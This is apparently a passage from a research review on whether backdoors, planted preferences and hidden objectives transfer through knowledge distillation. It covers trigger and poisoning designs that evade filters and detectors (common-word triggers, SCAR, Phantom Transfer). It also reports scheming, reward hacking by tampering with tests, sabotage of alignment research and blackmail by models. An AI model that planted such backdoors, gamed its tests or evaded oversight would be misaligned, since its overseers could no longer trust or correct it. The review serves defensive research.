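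It is unknown whether backdoors also transfer between different base models, because Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours. In their Pythia experiments, the strongest transfer through number lists between different models also tended to come after long training that damaged the students' general language ability. A preference is easier to detect than a backdoor, because any rise in the probability of "dog" counts as transfer. A backdoor shows only if the planted answer becomes more likely than the normal one. Dubiński and colleagues' student models acquired more than a quarter of their teachers' tendency toward French but still answered most triggered questions in English. If a different base model weakened a backdoor as much as it weakened the preference for cats between Qwen and Llama, the student would probably never show the backdoor.

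## When does a backdoor reach a student that shares no weights with the teacher?

A student that shares no weights with the teacher can learn a backdoor only from its training data, the inputs and the teacher's answers to them. Clean inputs usually don't teach it the backdoor because they lack the trigger. But the backdoor may still transfer if some inputs happen to resemble the trigger, if the teacher's probabilities contain traces of the planted behaviour, or if an attacker designed the teacher or the text it writes to pass the backdoor on through distillation.

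The image experiments use students whose architecture differs from the teacher's, so none of them could start as a copy of the teacher. The language-model experiments use only pretrained students, not freshly initialized ones, and some of these students start from the teacher's own base model.

### Synthetic images that drift toward the trigger

A defender without images from the task can use data-free distillation, which relies on synthetic or unrelated images. Hong and colleagues tried three such methods on the ten backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers whose backdoors had not survived distillation on clean images, using students half as wide as their teachers. Depending on the method, between three and eight of the ten backdoors reached the student with an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%.

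Two of the methods create images on which the teacher $T$ and the student $S$ disagree as much as possible:

$$\max_x \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

The student then learns to agree with the teacher on those images, and the search repeats. This efficiently finds whatever the student has not yet learned, including the backdoor.

In an invented example with only two classes, the teacher gives a clean image of a truck a 98% probability of being a truck, and the student gives it 90%. The KL divergence is about 0.05. When the trigger is added, the teacher gives a 98% probability to airplane, while the student, which has no backdoor, still gives 98% to truck. The divergence rises to about 3.7, more than 70 times as large. A search for inputs on which the two models disagree therefore tends to move toward the trigger, even though it uses no information about the trigger.

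The table gives the student's ASR, in percent, for one of these methods (ZSKT), with and without a defence that Hong and colleagues designed.

| Backdoor | Synthetic images | Synthetic images with the defence | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patch (BadNets) | 96.9 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Optimized 3 × 3 square (Trojan) | 96.8 | 33.3 | 1.7 |
| Watermark (Trojan) | 93.9 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| Overlay (Blend) | 74.4 | 23.1 | 4.3 |
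| Optimized 8 × 8 square (Trojan) | 57.2 | 9.3 | 17.8 |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean of all ten | 48.3 | 10.3 | 5.5 |

The result also depends on the teacher. When the teacher had 40 layers instead of 16, the grid patch's attack success rate in the student was only 4.6%.

The third method uses crops from a single large photograph, which the teacher has no influence on. The grid patch still reached the student with an ASR of 99.6%, and the watermark with 100%. Hong and colleagues conclude that the teacher's probabilities on unfamiliar images can carry the backdoor. They also note that the watermark looks like random noise, so some altered crops may resemble it by accident. Either way, unrelated images are a riskier transfer set than images from the task. This agrees with Li, Ying and colleagues' finding that random text passes on preferences more strongly than medical questions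 do.

The defence, called ABD, first tries to keep trigger-like images out of the training. It relies on the observation that a trigger usually works through a few channels, while an ordinary picture needs many. If $\tilde{T}$ is a copy of the teacher with the channels of its last layers in random order, its answers to ordinary pictures change a lot, but its answers to triggered pictures often stay the same. ABD therefore calculates

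$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \log D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde{T}(x)\,\|\,T(x)\big)$$

and treats a low score as suspicious. In one test, a triggered image had a lower score than a clean one about 98% of the time. ABD steers the image search away from suspicious images or, when the images are fixed, reduces their weight in the loss.

Some shuffles fail to expose the trigger, so ABD can also clean the student near the end of training. It looks for a single small change $\delta$ that alters the student's answers to as many images as possible, and trains the student to ignore it:

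$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,S_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

In a test with randomly chosen shuffles, the shuffling step alone lowered the watermark's attack success rate to 57.0%, the cleaning step alone to 44.1%, and both together to 22.5%.

ABD also lowered mean accuracy, from about 78% to 72%. With crops from the photograph, removing most of the watermark backdoor lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. Distillation on 10,000 clean images gave a lower mean ASR than ABD and higher accuracy, about 75.5%, so a defender who can collect real images from the task has little reason to use synthetic ones.

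### Triggers made of common words

Real text can also resemble a trigger if the trigger consists of common words. De Muri and colleagues tested this in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, after checking six ordinary backdoors. Each made a Llama 2 model comply with harmful requests when its trigger was present. They distilled these models into a clean Llama 2 chat model by matching their probabilities on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset.

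None of the students complied with more than 5.7% of triggered requests. The results from five of the six teachers are weak evidence, because those teachers complied with only 10% to 37% of triggered requests, which left little backdoor behavior to transfer. The sixth teacher complied with 93.3%. Its student complied with 2.0% of requests with the trigger and 1.3% without it, even though the student came from the same model family and learned from the teacher's probabilities.

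De Muri and colleagues then built a trigger from three words that are common in the transfer set but rarely appear together, so the teacher hardly ever shows the planted behaviour during distillation. But each word alone makes the planted answer slightly more likely, and the student is trained on that slight increase thousands of times.

An invented example shows why this can be enough. Suppose a teacher answers in French with log-odds of –12 when none of the three words is present, and each word adds 5:

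| Trigger words in the prompt | Log-odds of French | Probability of French |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | –12 | 0.0006% |
| 1 | –7 | 0.09% |
| 2 | –2 | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% |

A user who reads the teacher's answers to prompts with only one of the three trigger words will see French in about 1 of every 1,100 answers. But that one word multiplies the odds of French by 148, and a student that matches the teacher's probabilities can learn this factor for each word separately. If the student combines the words as the teacher does, it answers in French 95% of the time when all three appear. This explanation doesn't require the two models to share weights.

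In the experiments, the planted behaviours were answering in French and complying with harmful requests. The table gives the share of the student's answers that showed each behaviour, with and without the trigger.

| Teacher and student | Student's relation to the teacher | French, with / without | Harmful, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 3B | Smaller model, same family | 62.8% / 1.9% | 23.9% / 1.9% |
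| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | Smaller model, same family | 49.7% / 1.7% | 63.3% / 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Same family and size | 62.8% / 1.9% | 25.3% / 5.1% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Different developer | 68.6% / 3.3% | 20.7% / 21.1% |

The Mistral student, which comes from a different model family than its teacher, clearly acquired the French backdoor, at least as strongly as the other students did. The results for harmful answers are harder to interpret. The Mistral student gave harmful answers just as often without the trigger as with it, so it had lost some of its safety training but had not learned a backdoor. The Qwen student was somewhere in between.

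Transfer became stronger as more training prompts contained at least one trigger word, and prompts with exactly one accounted for most of the effect. The attacker therefore has to guess what text the defender will use. A trigger chosen for Alpaca produced French answers in 62.8% of cases when the student was distilled on Alpaca, 50.2% on programming tasks, 13.4% on a collection of real conversations and 10.6% on mathematics. A defender can lower the risk by using a transfer set that outsiders can't predict, although many common words appear in almost any English text.

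Full fine-tuning did not stop the backdoor here, although it had stopped a French backdoor in Feng and colleagues' experiment with number lists. At the same learning rate, fully fine-tuned students answered in French about 64% of the time and students with small adapters about 67%. The two experiments may differ because these students could learn the French answers directly from the teacher's probabilities.

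### Probabilities reveal more than sampled text

If the signal is in the probabilities, a student that sees only sampled text should miss most of it. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) directly compared distillation from probabilities with distillation from sampled text in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They backdoored a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to refuse to answer when a prompt contained a trigger. The four triggers were the made-up word "BadMagic", two random five-digit numbers, and a set of three common words from the distillation data. The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of triggered prompts.

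Each teacher had a student of the same size that started from the teacher's base model, and a smaller student that started from another pretrained model in the same family. Every student trained on its teacher's responses to 3,000 questions or on 3,000 number lists. For the questions, both forms of distillation used the same prompts and differed only in the loss.

Students trained on sampled text refused 1.72% of triggered prompts on average, slightly less than the 2.19% for models that had not been distilled. Students trained on probabilities averaged 20.47%. The table shows the results for the questions, where transfer was strongest.

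| Student | Start | Common words, sampled text | Common words, probabilities | Other three triggers, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B | Teacher's base model | 3.0% | 69.0% | 10.5–17.0% |
| Qwen 0.6B | Smaller pretrained model | 0.0% | 19.0% | 6.5–11.0% |
| Gemma 4B | Teacher's base model | 1.5% | 85.5% | 41.5–46.0% |
| Gemma 2B | Smaller pretrained model | 0.0% | 56.5% | 17.0–27.0% |

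The smaller Gemma student can't hold a copy of its teacher's weights, but it still refused more than half of the prompts containing the common-word trigger. The same-size students acquired more of every backdoor. Either the base they share with the teacher or their larger size could explain this, since the experiment changed both.

The last column is surprising because a student trained on ordinary questions should have no opportunity to learn about "BadMagic". These students may have learned to refuse whenever a prompt contains something out of place. Mansurov and colleagues compared triggered prompts with clean ones but not with prompts that contained other odd strings. Sumit and colleagues did include that control. Most of the figures also come from a single training run.

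The teachers repeated one planted refusal almost word for word, but the students refused in their own words and never produced the planted sentence in full. This suggests that the students learned when to refuse and relied on their earlier training for how to do so, which a student with random weights could not do. It may also explain why these refusals transferred while the ordinary backdoors that De Muri and colleagues tested did not. A chat model already refuses some requests, but complying with harmful ones goes against its training.

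Sampled text can still pass on some of what a teacher has learned. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a science test, and had them write lists of numbers. Training on these lists raised the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen student's score on the test questions from 50.0% to 56.3%, while lists from an ordinary teacher lowered it to 47.4%. They argue that fine-tuning on a whole subject changes the teacher's choices almost everywhere, whereas a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present.

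A defender who distils a suspect language model should therefore train the student on sampled text rather than probabilities, and may lose little accuracy by doing so. The four students of the teachers trained on ARC-Challenge averaged 75.9% on its test questions after learning from sampled responses, and 75.2% after learning from probabilities. But 3,000 examples are few, and a much larger set could still transmit a backdoor that a small one does not. Dubiński and colleagues' shared-base student began to answer in French only after about 3.4 million sampled number lists.

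### Teachers prepared for distillation

An attacker can also train the teacher specifically to pass its backdoor on to students. Ge and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 as the Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attack (ADBA). *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attacker trains the teacher together with a shadow student that imitates it, and adjusts the teacher until the shadow student has the backdoor too. According to De Muri and colleagues, the original version assumed that the attacker knows exactly which data the real student will train on.

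Chen, Li and colleagues introduced SCAR, a method that produces a teacher with a dormant backdoor. The teacher classifies triggered images correctly, but students that learn to imitate it on clean images misclassify triggered ones. This is possible because a student never copies its teacher exactly. The attacker uses a simulated student to find which small features of the teacher's answers will cause an imitator to make these errors.

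The SCAR experiments used CIFAR-10 and 50 classes of ImageNet. The teacher was a ResNet-50 and the simulated student a ResNet-18. Each real student had one of three architectures that the attacker had not used. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on triggered images.

| Model | CIFAR-10, matching outputs | CIFAR-10, matching features | ImageNet, matching outputs | ImageNet, matching features |
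|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (ResNet-50) | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 81.7% | 74.3% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 99.0% | 98.2% | 72.9% | 57.6% |
| EfficientViT | 86.3% | 77.3% | 53.6% | 53.0% |

A simpler attack planted ADBA's backdoor and then hid it with fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 6.9% in the teacher and 31% to 99% in its students. On ImageNet, the ASR stayed below 50% in every student. SCAR's simulated student therefore helps the backdoor transfer. Without it, SCAR's ASR under output matching on CIFAR-10 fell to between 31% and 83%.

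The choice of trigger matters even more. When a plain white patch replaced SCAR's optimized trigger, the ASR fell to about 1–2%. The attacker had tuned the optimized trigger to mislead a clean teacher and its student before planting any backdoor. Part of the attack's success may therefore come from an ordinary weakness of image classifiers, which small, carefully chosen changes can often mislead. Chen, Li and colleagues list an ASR of 0% for students of a clean teacher, but that is hard to reconcile with a trigger tuned to mislead such networks. It is unclear whether those students were tested with the same trigger. Wang and Zhao, whose transferable backdoor needs no simulated student, warn researchers to check for this weakness.

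Inspecting the teacher can miss the backdoor. Neural Cleanse, a detector that looks for unusually small changes that push all images into one class, failed to flag the attacker's class in any of three SCAR teachers. In one, it flagged two harmless classes instead. A second detector, SCALE-UP, found nothing. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that developers should always test the student, even when the teacher has passed every check.

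### Cleaning the teacher's features

When a student imitates the teacher's internal activity, an attacker has more ways to pass on a backdoor, but the defender can also try to clean that activity before the student trains on it. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem on four image datasets. When students matched the teacher's features, two backdoors built to transfer had attack success rates of about 50% to 96% in the students. A third backdoor, which was not built to transfer, reached only 6% to 24%.

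Their defence, RobustKD, is based on their observation that the features of backdoored networks vary more than those of clean ones. It adds a correction to the teacher's features $F$ and adjusts it to lower their variance while keeping the classification correct:

$$F' = F + m\,p, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(F') + \operatorname{Var}(F')$$

Here $p$ is a correction of the same size as $F$, and $m$ sets its strength. The student learns from $F'$ instead of $F$.

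With RobustKD, the ASR in the main tests was between 0.7% and 10.5%, and accuracy was typically about 3 to 4 percentage points lower than with ordinary feature distillation. The CKD backdoor survived more strongly when teacher and student had similar structures. With the same teacher design, the ASR was 13.3% in a student of the same width and 10.9% in one of the same depth, compared with 3.3% to 4.3% in two less similar students. Chen, Zhao and colleagues think that a student with a similar structure learns more of everything its teacher has learned, including the backdoor. This fits the general pattern, but the evidence is limited, because the LBA backdoor showed no such difference and one student with a very different structure from its teacher still had an ASR of 10.5% for CKD.

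When the attacker also trained the backdoored teacher to have a low feature variance, 13% to 19% of triggered images still fooled the students. A more basic problem is that RobustKD's published procedure uses the attack success rate (ASR) to choose the strength of the correction. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, so the defence might do worse in practice. RobustKD also does not carry over to distillation on output probabilities.

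### Poisoned text

An attacker who controls the transfer set doesn't need a backdoored teacher to backdoor the student. *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation* (2025) covers the simplest case, where the teacher is clean and the attacker adds manipulated images with triggers to the data. A defender who inspects the data may notice such images, but poisoned text can be much harder to recognize.

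In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer briefly, then had it answer the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns connected with the subject, or in which a second model detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining answers looked like ordinary short answers, such as a definition of an API or a temperature in Fahrenheit.

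Students trained on these answers often named the subject when asked for their favourite leader, country or religion, even when teacher and student came from different developers. After training on 20,000 answers from a Gemma 3 teacher, a Llama student named Reagan in 74% of answers and a Qwen student in 96%, while students trained on unbiased answers never did. But a newer Gemma model named Reagan in only 6% of answers, and the Qwen student named Catholicism in only 12% after training on pro-Catholic answers.

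Lists of numbers passed on preferences much more weakly between separately pretrained models, probably because they lack the wording and framing of ordinary sentences. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all language models learn similar associations between such details and well-known subjects. Consistent with this, the most open-ended prompts passed on the preference much better than moderately open-ended ones. With 5,000 poisoned answers about Catholicism, students named it more than 50% of the time in the first case and less than 20% in the second.

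They could not reproduce the effect with steering vectors, though. Unfiltered text from a steered teacher expressed the preference openly but transferred it less well than filtered text from an instructed teacher. The cause of the transfer is therefore still uncertain.

The same method can plant a conditional preference. The researchers had one model rewrite the prompts with a slant toward Reagan and answer them with a slant toward Catholicism. They then removed explicit references to both and mixed in an equal amount of clean data. Students named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz. Mentioning the United States had a smaller effect. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the preference, worked much worse, so an attacker can't assume every pairing will work.

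Draganov and colleagues tested eleven ways to clean the data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the subject after training on data cleaned by each of four methods.

| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Removal by a model that knows the attack and the subject | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
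| Removal by a classifier trained on the poisoned data | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

The model that was told how the attack worked flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, although the same kind of filter caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. Rewriting at least halved the effect in this student for three of the four subjects, though Draganov and colleagues call its benefit marginal. It was less effective in the larger GPT-4.1, where mentions of Reagan fell only from 80% to 60%. Rewriting changes the words but keeps much of the content, so it should weaken a signal in the wording without removing one in the content.

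Questioning the trained model worked better than filtering when the preference was unconditional. A judge found something odd in 100% of tests that asked such a model about its preferences, compared with 30% for a clean model. The same questions worked much less well on the conditional version because they rarely included the trigger.

All the students in these experiments were pretrained. If shared associations from pretraining explain the transfer, a student without pretraining would first have to learn those associations from the transfer set. It might then acquire a weaker preference or need more text to acquire an equally strong one. No experiment has yet tested which happens.

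### Accidental and deliberate transfer

An attacker who does not plan for distillation has good reason to keep a backdoor from affecting the teacher's behaviour on clean inputs, where any trace could reveal it. Distilling into a newly initialized student protects well against such a backdoor, at least in image classifiers, as long as the student learns from the teacher's outputs on real images from the task. The protection weakens when the defender uses synthetic images or trains the student to copy the teacher's internal features.

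The outcome is less certain for language models. Nobody designed the trigger "BadMagic" to survive distillation, but after distillation on the teacher's probabilities, the smaller Gemma student refused 17% of prompts that contained it. That student was pretrained and may have learned only to refuse odd prompts. A randomly initialized student might be less likely to inherit the backdoor, but it would also need far more text from the teacher, which gives small traces of the backdoor more opportunity to accumulate.

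Giving the student new weights does not reliably protect against an attacker who expects distillation. It removes anything stored in the old weights, but SCAR puts the information the backdoor needs into the teacher's answers. Changing the student's architecture does not solve this, since SCAR worked on three architectures that the attacker had not simulated. Training on sampled text hides the probabilities that common-word triggers depend on, but Phantom Transfer still works.

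Attackers also have reason to expect distillation. De Muri and colleagues point out that developers commonly distil capable public models, often on well-known datasets. If defenders began to distil every suspect model as a precaution, preparing for it would be an obvious step for attackers. Defenders can make this harder by keeping the transfer set private, and they should test the student after distillation. The student may even be easier to test than the teacher, because a backdoor that is dormant in a SCAR teacher is active in its students, where a detector could find it.

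## Can retraining by distillation remove a hidden objective?

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues but does not reveal in ordinary testing. In the most worrying case, which researchers call scheming, the model behaves well because it recognizes that it is being trained or tested, and would behave differently if it expected to get away with it. Backdoored models also pass ordinary tests, and in both cases further training may only hide the problem. Distillation into new weights removes many backdoors, so it might remove a hidden objective too.

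### Lee's argument for a fresh student

Bruce Lee makes the hopeful case in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. A deceptive model that gives only safe answers supplies only safe training data, so a fresh student should become what its teacher pretends to be. Lee supports this with a four-step account that he calls speculative:

1. Neural networks interpolate within their training distribution, so they treat new inputs much like the training inputs that resemble them.
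2. A fresh student builds its internal structure from the teacher's outputs alone.
3. If those outputs show only safe behaviour, safe behaviour is what the student learns.
4. The hidden behaviour may lie outside what the outputs cover, and a student without the old weights could reach it only by extrapolating.

He expects a better chance of getting an honest model, not a guarantee.

The second step has the best evidence. In the oracle-matching experiment, the starting weights alone determined how fast a removed skill returned. The suppressed teachers are an even closer parallel, because they retained a skill that their outputs didn't show, and their freshly initialized students largely lacked it. An objective in the teacher's weights that didn't affect any output should likewise be absent from a freshly initialized student.

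But those students also trained on their teachers' poor predictions of Korean text, which is help that a deceptive model would not provide. A commenter on the forum post by Lee and colleagues described one kind of suppressed teacher as roughly a rule that produces noise whenever a text looks harmful. Distilling such a teacher is then much like using the rule to filter the training data, and nobody can write a rule like that for an objective they haven't found.

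The first and fourth steps are doubtful as general claims about language models. Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. For example, fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it endorse extremist politics. A student that sees a few subtly bad answers may therefore develop behaviour far outside its training data.

Lee also cites subliminal learning as support, arguing that traits pass from teacher to student only when the two share an initialization. Later experiments have weakened this point. Tang, Anand and Paulo found some transfer of preferences between separately pretrained models, and Draganov and colleagues found strong transfer through ordinary-looking answers.

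That leaves the third step, whether a model with a hidden objective really does produce outputs that show only safe behaviour.

### How an objective differs from a backdoor

A hidden objective is most like a backdoor when it affects behaviour only under a rare condition. A model that misbehaves only when its input suggests that nobody is monitoring it has, in effect, a backdoor with a very broad trigger. If no input in the transfer set suggests this, the student is never trained on the misbehaviour.

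Other hidden objectives would have no trigger and would affect ordinary answers all the time, so leaving triggers out of the distillation data wouldn't help. For example, a model might have the hidden goal of increasing one software company's sales. When two products suit a user equally well, an unbiased model would recommend the company's product half the time, but this model recommends it 55% of the time. Each recommendation is defensible on its own, and a reviewer who reads 100 of them can't detect the bias because the standard error is 5 percentage points. Across 100,000 recommendations the standard error is only 0.16 points, so a student has more than enough data to learn the bias.

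A hidden objective may also be tied to skills that developers want to keep. A backdoor often has little to do with the ordinary task, so a student can learn the task without learning the backdoor. But a model that has learned to work out what its graders reward may use that ability both to solve problems and to cheat. A student trained to imitate that model's solutions may also learn the ability.

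Whether retraining by distillation removes a hidden objective also depends on how the objective arose. Ordinary training would never make a model react to the trigger "BadMagic", so a backdoor of that kind does not come back by itself once the poisoned examples are gone. But if an objective arose because training rewarded it, similar training could create it again.

Finally, a scheming teacher might choose its answers to influence what the student learns. With an image classifier, an attacker has to prepare the teacher in advance to pass on a backdoor deliberately, as in the SCAR experiments. A capable language model that knows its answers will train another model could in principle prepare the data without an attacker's help.

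### Choosing what the teacher demonstrates

Greenblatt's proposal in *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (Redwood Research, 2025) relies more on control over the data than on new weights. The student is a weaker model, possibly randomly initialized, that developers are confident is not seriously misaligned. It learns to imitate the strong model's trajectories, which are full records of that model's work on tasks.

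When developers first train a strong model, they have to use whatever data and tasks make it most capable, even if some of them teach bad habits. Once the model exists, developers can use it to demonstrate its abilities on almost any tasks, so they can pick ones that don't encourage the bad habits and discard any trajectories that still show them.

Greenblatt's main example is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by tampering with the tests that grade its code. Suppose a model hacked often during reinforcement learning and became a schemer as a result. Developers might be able to train it to stop hacking on one set of tasks. The scheming could well survive this training, but the model's work on those tasks would now contain little hacking, and a student trained on that work might acquire the skills without whatever made the teacher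 scheme.

Greenblatt gives two reasons why filtering out the hacking during the original training, though simpler, may not work. First, partly hacked trajectories can make up a large share of the data and still teach the model something useful, so filtering could discard a lot of useful data. Second, reinforcement learning rewards any hack that the filter misses, which trains the model toward those hacks. A filter for distillation data doesn't have this second problem, so it can be less reliable and still be good enough.

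A more speculative hope is that the student might predict what many different agents with the teacher's visible record would do, rather than act as one coherent agent. Some of those agents would have poor strategies that developers could catch, and none would control the student's internal activations. Developers could then train the student to imitate humans or a weaker, trusted model, and recover the lost skill with a little reinforcement learning. Greenblatt warns that the reinforcement learning could bring the scheming back, because it selects for more capable behaviour and the most capable agent the student can imitate is the schemer.

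The proposal can fail in three main ways:

- **Subtly bad data.** The trajectories may contain hacks or sabotage that neither people nor models notice. This is especially likely if the data has to include alignment research, which a schemer would have reason to sabotage.
- **The same internal structure.** Even harmless trajectories contain a lot of information about the model that produced them. Training may lead the student to a similar internal structure, with the same objective.
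- **Training biases.** Perhaps training any sufficiently capable model to perform well tends to produce a schemer. Greenblatt considers this case close to hopeless.

Better filtering addresses only the sabotage in the training data. If 1,000 of a million trajectories contain sabotage, a filter that catches 90% of them still leaves 100, probably the subtlest ones.

Greenblatt suggests using the training process to find sabotage in the trajectories the student is trained on. A student that begins as a weak, honest model can't recognize sophisticated sabotage. By the end of training, it may understand the sabotage but lie about it. In between, there may be a period when it understands and still answers honestly, and developers could question it then. Putting the most suspicious trajectories last would make such a period more likely, as would asking questions in a format unlike the one the student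 is learning to imitate.

Distilling the results of reinforcement learning back into a base model takes very little compute compared with the reinforcement learning itself, so developers could repeat the procedure many times. Greenblatt is less sure about replacing pretraining, and doesn't know whether anyone could match GPT-4.5's base model with a fifth of the original compute. Models that reason in internal vectors instead of readable text would also be harder to distil, because the student would have to reconstruct more hidden reasoning. Overall, Greenblatt rates the approach as mildly to moderately promising.

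### Starting from the original base model

In Greenblatt's central case, the student starts as the same base model that the teacher's reinforcement learning started from. Lee's argument depends on teacher and student having different initializations, so the two proposals differ on where the student should start.

If reinforcement learning created the objective, a student that starts from the teacher's base model doesn't have it, so nothing in the student's weights needs removing. But training the student to imitate the teacher can move its weights toward the teacher's. Reinforcement learning may change the weights too much for Cloud and colleagues' theorem to apply, but the experiments on French answers and chess cheating show that traits can still pass to a student that shares the teacher's base. Greenblatt's second route to failure is therefore more likely with a shared base than with a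 fresh start.

A developer with enough money could pretrain a model closely related to the base model and use it as the student, since such models acquired a much weaker preference in Tang and colleagues' experiments. No one has shown that this works for hidden objectives, and pretraining another model would sacrifice the low cost that makes Greenblatt's proposal attractive.

The proposal also assumes that the problem arose after pretraining. Greenblatt thinks this is reasonable for base models not much more powerful than those of 2025. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, much as sequence distillation does. If a hidden objective came from that stage,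 repeating the stage with a similar teacher could recreate the objective. The team does not claim that the finding holds for other model families.

### Why removing bad examples often fails

The same team tested filtering directly in Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), which studied three traits of Gemini models: a tendency to blackmail in a contrived office scenario, a refusal to believe that the year is 2026, and distress after repeated criticism.

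The student, the base version of Gemini 3 Flash, trained on answers to 10,000 prompts from the public training data of an Olmo model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student blackmailed and doubted the date. When the answers came from the Olmo data or from two other companies' models, both traits were much weaker. The prompts were the same in these comparisons, so the difference came from the answers. Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on who wrote the answers.

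The team then looked for the prompts responsible. For blackmail, it picked the 540 prompts where either model's answer involved roleplay. For date confusion, it picked the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date.

| Treatment of the selected prompts | Treatment of the rest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | Olmo answers | Trait appears |
| Olmo answers | Gemini answers | Trait largely disappears |
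| Removed | Gemini answers | Almost no change |

So a small set of good answers prevented the trait, but deleting the bad answers did not. The team suggests that when the clearest examples are missing, the student draws on related behaviour in the remaining data. It argues against subliminal learning as the cause because the teacher and student have different initial weights. Tang and colleagues found transfer between unrelated models, which weakens that argument. A better argument is that the students blackmailed more often than their teachers did, which simple copying would not explain.

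Other evidence supports this. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, removed examples of habits such as bold formatting, political lean or telling users that their feelings are valid, and most of the habits hardly changed. These are matters of style, but *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* describes a result close to Greenblatt's own example. Researchers removed every reward-hacking episode from distillation data, and the student was still misaligned. Changing the original training was more effective. Adding one line that described reward hacking as acceptable reduced the final misalignment by 75–90%, although the model hacked more than 99% of the time.

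For Greenblatt's proposal, this means developers should replace doubtful demonstrations with good ones from another source rather than just delete them. That is feasible for blackmail, where any well-behaved model can supply the roleplay answers. It is harder for a hidden objective, because developers don't know which prompts matter. For the most difficult tasks, the suspect model may also be the only one that can write the answers.

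### Misalignment that passes through harmless answers

Even if a filter removed every harmful answer, the student could still learn whatever the harmless ones reveal about the teacher. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured how much misalignment passes to the student despite filtering. They made teachers by fine-tuning aligned chat models on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. They then used a separate model to remove misaligned answers from the teachers' responses to harmless prompts, and trained students that started as the same aligned models on the rest.

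Each student learned in one of three ways: by imitating sampled answers, by matching the teacher's full probabilities on those answers, or by on-policy distillation. The table shows how often Llama students gave misaligned but coherent answers in later tests. The original model gave such answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers 83.3%.

| Training method | Harmless questions on many topics | Mathematics problems |
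|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

When the questions were broad, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than training on answers sampled from the teacher, even though the on-policy student never trains on text the teacher wrote. Filtering out the student's own misaligned answers before each update made no difference after three passes.

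Askin and colleagues then separated the effect of the text from the effect of the teacher that scored it. When students matched a misaligned teacher's probabilities on the textbook solutions to the mathematics problems, which no model had written, 21.8% of their answers were still misaligned. In another test, the teacher was a Qwen model misaligned on medical tutoring, and the answers came either from that teacher or from a model misaligned on sports summaries. The students' misalignment was 52.8% with the teacher's own answers and 51.7% with the sports model's. When the sports model was the teacher, misalignment was only 16.4% with its own answers and 12.8% with the medical model's. A developer who inspects only the text would therefore miss most of what affects misalignment when the student learns from probabilities.

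Distillation can also go in the reverse direction, from an aligned teacher to a misaligned student. When Askin and colleagues tried this, all three methods brought misalignment close to its original level. Because these students started out compromised, the result is encouraging for a developer who has a trusted teacher of equal ability. But the researchers measured only visible behaviour, and Min and colleagues' relearning tests show how much can remain after that behaviour is gone.

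The strength of the teacher's trait matters as well. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two chat models' tendency to refuse harmful requests by subtracting a steering vector from their activations. The steered models answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and students from the same model family trained on the answers. The researchers then gave all the models 100 harmful requests and calculated

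$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{steered}} - S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{steered}} - T_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

where $T$ is the share of harmful requests that the teacher complied with and $S$ is the share for its student. The control student learned from the unsteered teacher. A $\tau$ of 0 means no transfer and a $\tau$ of 1 means complete transfer.

| Steering strength | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
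|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 teacher | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama-2 student | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| $\tau$ for Llama-2 | – | –0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 teacher | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
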